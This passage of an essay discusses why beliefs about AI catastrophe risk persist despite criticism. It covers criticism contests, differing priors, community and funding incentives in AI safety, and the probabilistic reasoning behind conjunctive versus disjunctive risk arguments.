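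GiveWell also chose a subject on which it was likely to concede. Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell explained that it wanted criticism that was fairly easy to evaluate and likely to affect its next funding decisions. This focus is sensible for a first contest, but it leaves out objections to how GiveWell measures good, which makes the contest an example of what Nielsen called "EA judo".

Two other contests covered broader questions, and their effects are harder to assess. The effective altruism criticism contest of 2022 drew 341 entries and awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them. One winner, Alex Bates's review of GiveWell's model, also earned an honourable mention from GiveWell, so at least one entry reached people who could act on it. But the judges were choosing good criticism, and no organisation had promised to change anything in response.

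Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 offered $225,000 for essays on when AI would match humans and how likely people were to lose control of it. Quintin Pope, who later helped write the parody of the counting argument, won one of the first prizes. He argued that human evolution is not evidence that AI will suddenly become both capable and misaligned. The judges said they did not endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning essays, and they could find an essay useful without changing their own probability estimates.

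### Priors, careers and status

People who reason perfectly can still disagree if they start from different assumptions. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with the same probabilities can't disagree once they know each other's conclusions. Real people rarely share a starting point. Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and a worried person gives it 25%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming. The sceptic moves to 0.2% and the worried person to 40%, so the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

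This may explain part of what the institute found, but it doesn't explain where the starting points came from. Those may come from the communities people belong to. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When a group's members have mostly read the same authors, shared assumptions can make their agreement look like independent confirmation.

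Money and careers may also keep people from changing their minds. Someone paid to reduce AI risk who decides that the risk is tiny may lose a job and many colleagues. Much of the field has depended on a few funders, and Open Philanthropy, one of the largest, also paid for the 2023 study and recommended some of its concerned participants. But these incentives can't be the whole explanation, because most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters whose income did not depend on AI being safe, and their estimates hardly moved either.

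In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine the AI safety community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize contests. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other there. A newcomer may learn from the same small network which problems are important, whom to trust and where to find work. Someone who rejects the central claims will probably leave or never join, so the views of those who remain can look very stable even if many individuals have changed their minds.

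In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. People might follow their peers out of conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that they would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Under either explanation, a counterexample should have more effect if a respected member of the group accepts it, so the order in which people changed their minds would not show which explanation is right.

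### When one counterexample should change little

Someone can also rationally concede a counterexample and keep the belief. Suppose she first gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then finds four independent arguments for it, each of which triples the odds. Her odds become 81 to 9, or 90%. If a counterexample completely refutes one of the arguments, her odds fall to 27 to 9, and she should still be 75% confident. If she had relied on a single argument as strong as all four together, the same counterexample would have taken her back to 10%.

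How much an objection should change someone's mind depends as much on how their arguments fit together as on how many they have. The sceptics in the 2023 study thought that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five such steps and each has a 50% chance, the total is about 3%, and showing that one step has only a 5% chance cuts it to 0.3%. One of the concerned participants thought instead that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five independent routes to disaster and each has a 20% chance, the total is 67%, and closing off one route completely still leaves 59%. One successful objection should therefore impress the sceptics much more than the concerned participant.

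Even with this defence, the woman with four arguments can't stay at 90%. The defence also works only if her arguments are independent. If three of them rely on the same premise, such as a sudden takeoff, a counterexample to that premise removes all three and leaves her at 25%.
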